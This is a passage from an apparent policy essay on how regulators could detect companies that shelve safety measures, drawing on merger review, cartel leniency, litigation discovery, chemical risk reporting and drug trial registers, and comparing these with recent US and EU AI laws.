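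Two years later, the EU's highest court annulled the decisions to accept the referrals. It ruled that the Commission may not "encourage or accept" a referral from an authority that has no power over the deal under its own national law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024).

Illumina made the sequencing machines that Grail and its competitors used, and the Commission feared that it would favour Grail. The purchase was probably not a killer acquisition, but the ruling applies equally to a buyer that wants to end a project.

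Some EU countries can still refer small deals to the European Commission. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU court backs US firms in competition case* reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, pointed out that several had given themselves the power to examine deals below their normal thresholds. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps companies share AI chips among many tasks. The Commission cleared the deal that December. European regulators could therefore review the purchase of an AI safety start-up, but only if a country with such a power noticed the deal and thought it mattered.

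The Commission seems to judge these deals well when it sees them. Buccirossi and colleagues examined five pharmaceutical deals reported to it and concluded that it had correctly assessed the risk of a killer acquisition in each, though they thought it could have designed its remedies better. Their proposed register is meant to cover deals the Commission doesn't see now, including licences and research agreements.

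For AI, such a register would need to include deals in which a developer hires a start-up's team without buying the company, as Anthropic did with Humanloop. It would be more useful if the developer had to report a year or two later whether it had continued the start-up's project. Even then, the register could not reveal a technique that a developer had built itself.

### Paying a cartel member to confess

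Leniency programmes give authorities a better way to detect agreements between competitors. The first member to report a cartel escapes its fine, and later ones get a smaller reduction or none. Each member knows that another could report first, so each has a reason to report quickly.

In the diesel case, Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the agreement. Volkswagen got a 45% leniency reduction for its help, and BMW got none. But the Commission did not raid the companies until October 2017, three years after the agreement had ended.

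*The Probability of Getting Caught* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated that American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in any given year. At 15% a year, about 44% of cartels would escape detection for five years. The estimate is only a rough guide because it predates modern leniency programmes and relies on cartels that the authorities eventually caught.

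Antitrust leniency programs, which reduce penalties for companies that confess to collusion, would help expose a decision by AI developers not to watermark their text only if several of them had secretly agreed to it. A developer that made the decision alone would have no partner to confess.

### Documents from private lawsuits

Legal discovery has exposed decisions by single companies to withhold findings about their products. *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science* (Wagner and Michaels, 2004) collects examples, including A.H. Robins, which sold a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield in the 1970s. Eight months after sales began, the company started a two-year study in baboons. One of eight animals died, and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus. Robins never gave the study to doctors.

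A Kansas court later upheld punitive damages against Robins, citing evidence that it had dropped or concealed studies with unfavourable results and had "consigned hundreds of documents to the furnace". Discovery can recover only what a company keeps or its staff remember.

A court can also keep documents secret after one victim's lawyers have found them. In 1984, a San Francisco jury found that Dow Corning had committed fraud in selling silicone breast implants, but a court order kept internal documents from the case secret until the early 1990s. Wagner and Michaels describe one of the company's studies, in which four dogs with implants seemed well after six months but had inflammation after two years. Dow Corning waited several years to release the results and then left out the bad ones.

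Both sides in a lawsuit may have reasons to accept secrecy. It protects the company's reputation and gets the injured person documents or a settlement sooner. Other customers have no say, even if they face the same risk. Secrecy also made it harder for outside scientists to judge Dow Corning's findings. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine found that silicone breast implants often ruptured or caused problems around the implant, but found no good evidence that they caused diseases elsewhere in the body.

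Disclosure was similarly slow in the social media cases. TikTok's review of its holdout group took more than three years to become public, and the findings of Meta's Project Mercury came out six years after the study began. Some of Kentucky's evidence against TikTok came out in October 2024 only because reporters could copy the text under the state's faulty redactions. A judge then sealed the whole complaint.

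Discovery is therefore an effective way to learn what a company knew, though usually after people have been hurt. It is less likely to uncover a shelved safeguard against small, widespread harms, because few victims would sue.

### A duty to report chemical risks

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act is meant to work earlier. Since 1977, it has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they learn something that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. They must report even without proof, and they can't wait until they have finished weighing the evidence.

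Many companies didn't comply. EPA found that some were doing their own risk assessments and wrongly dismissing serious results, such as tumours in animals. Some companies complained that the high penalties made it safer not to search their old files. The law allowed fines of up to $25,000 per day of violation, so hiding a study for ten years could in theory have cost a company more than $90 million.

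In 1991, EPA offered a partial amnesty to companies that searched their files for unreported studies. They would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) originally gave them until that October to submit the studies.

The companies sent in 11,000 studies, which Wagner and Michaels say was four times as many as EPA had received in the previous 15 years. By 1996, EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its 2026 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. That is an average of about 90 studies per company.

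The 11,000 studies may include doubtful cases as well as buried findings of serious harm, because companies with large archives had a reason to submit both. A company reached the $1 million limit after 167 studies at the lower rate, and any further study cost it nothing. Still, the amnesty showed that companies had kept thousands of relevant studies in their files despite a clear legal duty to disclose them.

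The duty has sometimes worked as Congress intended. In the late 1990s, companies' notices alerted EPA to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that persisted in the environment and had spread to people and wildlife worldwide. The American manufacturer stopped making it after talks with EPA, according to *Toxic Substances* by Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016). Several of them are former EPA officials and may be inclined to present the programme favourably, but the notices clearly came before the phase-out.

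The opposite happened with a related chemical, PFOA. DuPont had evidence in 1981 that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies. EPA should have learned of this then under the reporting law, but it found out only in 2001, from a lawyer who had obtained the company's documents through discovery in a private lawsuit. DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

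### Reports that nobody reads

A report can also reach the regulator and have little effect. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent EPA 16 reports about the dangers of GenX, its replacement for PFOA. EPA didn't publish toxicity assessments based on them until October 2021, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). In the meantime, GenX got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

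The Intercept also found that EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 but had published only one. EPA blamed a lack of money and staff. Two of its scientists said the reports went into "a black hole" and that nobody evaluated them. EPA said it reviewed each one but admitted its internal database could be hard to use.

Companies can also make reports less useful by claiming that parts of them are confidential. According to Wagner and Michaels, such claims hid the chemical's name or the company's in 20% to 25% of reports. When EPA had time to check, it found invalid claims, sometimes in half of them or more. An AI regulator with a small staff could easily have the same problem if developers sent it many confidential test results.

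Wagner and Michaels noticed that nearly all the reports concerned planned laboratory tests, and few concerned unexpected incidents. They suggest that the companies were acting rationally, because EPA could more easily find out later about a planned test than about an unexpected incident. A company has more reason to report results if other people already know about the experiment.

Section 8(e) doesn't require a company to report a safer substitute, so a manufacturer could warn EPA about the chemical it sells, shelve the substitute, and still comply.

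### What trial registers revealed

Drug regulators have done more to make sure that outsiders know about an experiment before it ends. Companies need permission to test a new drug on Americans, so the FDA has records of trials that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) used these records to identify trial results that doctors had not seen in journals.

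"Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, journals published only three as negative results and 11 in a form that made them look positive, while 22 were never published. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

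By then, public registers had begun to show outsiders which trials existed. In 2004, New York sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled and agreed to publish its trial results in an online register. Two outside researchers, Nissen and Wolski (2007), used this register to study the company's diabetes drug Avandia, and estimated that the drug increased the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after reviewing a large trial that didn't confirm the increased risk.

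Since 2007, American law has required sponsors to register most drug trials beyond phase 1 and to post the results, normally within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The FDA can impose large daily fines, but it didn't send its first formal notice of a violation until April 2021.

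Registration may also change how researchers present their results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large US-government-funded trials of heart-disease treatments from before and after 2000, when researchers began registering them. Significant benefits appeared in 57% of the earlier trials and 8% of the later ones. A plausible reason for the drop is that researchers could no longer choose their main measure after seeing the data, though treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

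Clinical trial registers are the closest existing model for detecting a shelved technique, because they list projects that companies abandoned. But they rarely show why a company stopped, and they omit work that never reached human trials.

### What AI laws require so far

The new AI laws mostly cover the most capable models, called frontier models, and the companies with the most money. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois has a similar law, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

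| Rule | What it adds | Would it reveal a technique that a developer built, tested and didn't use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days | Only if the developer chose to mention it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Only if the developer chose to mention it |
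| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, if auditors can read records of rejected safeguards |
| Safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI | A report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office | Possibly to the AI Office, probably not to the public |
| Whistleblower protections | Legal protection for staff who report certain dangers or violations | Yes, if someone knows about it and the law covers the danger |

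SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law could therefore apply to a filter against biological weapons, but it wouldn't apply to the kinds of technique most likely to reduce use, such as a break reminder, a less flattering chatbot or a watermark against cheating.

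Even for a weapons filter, a developer can describe the filter it uses and say nothing about a better one it rejected. It can't make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so claiming that nothing better existed would be legally risky. It can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years, and an investigator could ask for it.

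If a chatbot helped someone carry out an attack, an incident report might lead the authorities to ask whether the developer had a safeguard that would have prevented it. The harm would already have happened by then, as in most discovery cases.

Independent audits could find problems earlier, depending on what the auditors check. An auditor who only compares the developer's conduct with its published framework won't notice a missing safeguard if the framework never promised it. The auditor would also need to see test results and records of launch decisions. There is good reason to check these directly instead of relying on the company's account. American coal mines once had to send the government samples of the dust their workers breathed, and in the 1990s officials discovered that operators had tampered with hundreds of samples. According to Wagner and Michaels, suspicious samples came from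 about a third of the mines.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI agree to tell the AI Office what safeguards a model has and why they consider its remaining risks acceptable. The chapter covers large-scale manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta didn't. The European Commission can demand further documents from developers under the AI Act itself, so it could ask about rejected safeguards if it suspected there were any.

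### What a whistleblower can report

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the authorities if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

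These laws would strongly protect an engineer who knew that managers had switched off an effective bioweapons filter to save money. They would give much less protection to an OpenAI employee who wanted to disclose the unused text watermark in 2023, because no law required OpenAI to use it and the harm from undetected AI-written essays was far from catastrophic. A product manager or economist who saw the revenue estimates might also fall outside SB 53's definition of a protected employee, despite having the best evidence of a commercial motive.

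### Rules that would reveal unused safeguards

Some laws outside AI require companies to assess alternatives. Under the EU's chemicals law, REACH, a company that wants to keep using certain very dangerous substances must apply for permission. In its application, the company must analyse possible substitutes, including whether they are safer and whether it could afford them. The EU publishes a version of the analysis so that others, including makers of substitutes, can challenge it.

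British offshore oil operators have a related duty to show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they need to explain why they rejected further measures. An operator can reject a measure because of its cost, but it must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A similar rule for AI could require developers to report any safeguard that met their own targets in testing but that they hadn't deployed within a year. The report would describe the test results, the expected effect on use and revenue, and the reason for not deploying the safeguard. This would help answer all four questions, although a developer could still give a misleading reason. Such a report could have revealed OpenAI's survey results on its watermark well before the Wall Street Journal did.

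Registering experiments would make it harder for companies to omit information. Before testing a safety feature on many users, a company would record what the feature does, how many people will go without it and what the test will measure, then add the result later. If TikTok had registered its test, outsiders could have learned of the holdout group years earlier and seen whether TikTok planned to measure harm, viewing time or both.

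Early registration matters because without it, a company can stop a study before it produces an unwelcome result. Wagner and Michaels point out that a sponsor can blame limited resources or a design flaw, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. American pesticide rules partly address this problem by requiring manufacturers to report relevant evidence of harm even from discontinued studies.

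Wagner and Michaels argue that private research used in regulation should face the same scrutiny as publicly funded research, including requests for the underlying data. In AI, such requests would let outside researchers check whether a rejected filter really raised too many false alarms, though developers would first need to remove users' private conversations.

### Cost, attackers and the motive to stop looking

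A duty to report every experiment would be unmanageable for a company that runs thousands of A/B tests a year, but a narrower duty need not be expensive. EPA estimates that companies send it about 552 substantial-risk notices a year, and that each takes about 50 hours and costs about $5,000. At $5,000 per report, a developer that reported 200 safety experiments a year would spend about $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to fall under New York's law. The reports might cost more if lawyers reviewed every word.

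Publishing the details of a filter could also help attackers and competitors. Developers could send those details to a regulator and publish only the filter's purpose, test date and general result. But EPA's record suggests that relying on confidential files is risky.

The most difficult objection is that companies may stop looking for problems and remedies if they have to report what they find. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a safeguard worth 10 to the company. The expected gain is 2, so the company runs the test. But if the other four times out of five it had to report a result that added 2 to its expected legal claims, the test's expected cost would rise to 2.6, and the company would no longer run it.

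Under EPA's amnesty, companies searched their archives once they knew the most they would have to pay. A law could similarly limit the penalties for developers that report promptly, or stop claimants from using the reports as evidence in court. The second option would encourage more testing, but it would deprive injured people of evidence they might need.

Regulators can instead require the tests. Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must submit results from many standard studies, so it gains nothing by skipping them. An AI regulator could require tests for known problems, such as models flattering users or helping with weapons, and tests of the main published remedies. It would have more trouble requiring tests of a remedy known only to the developer.
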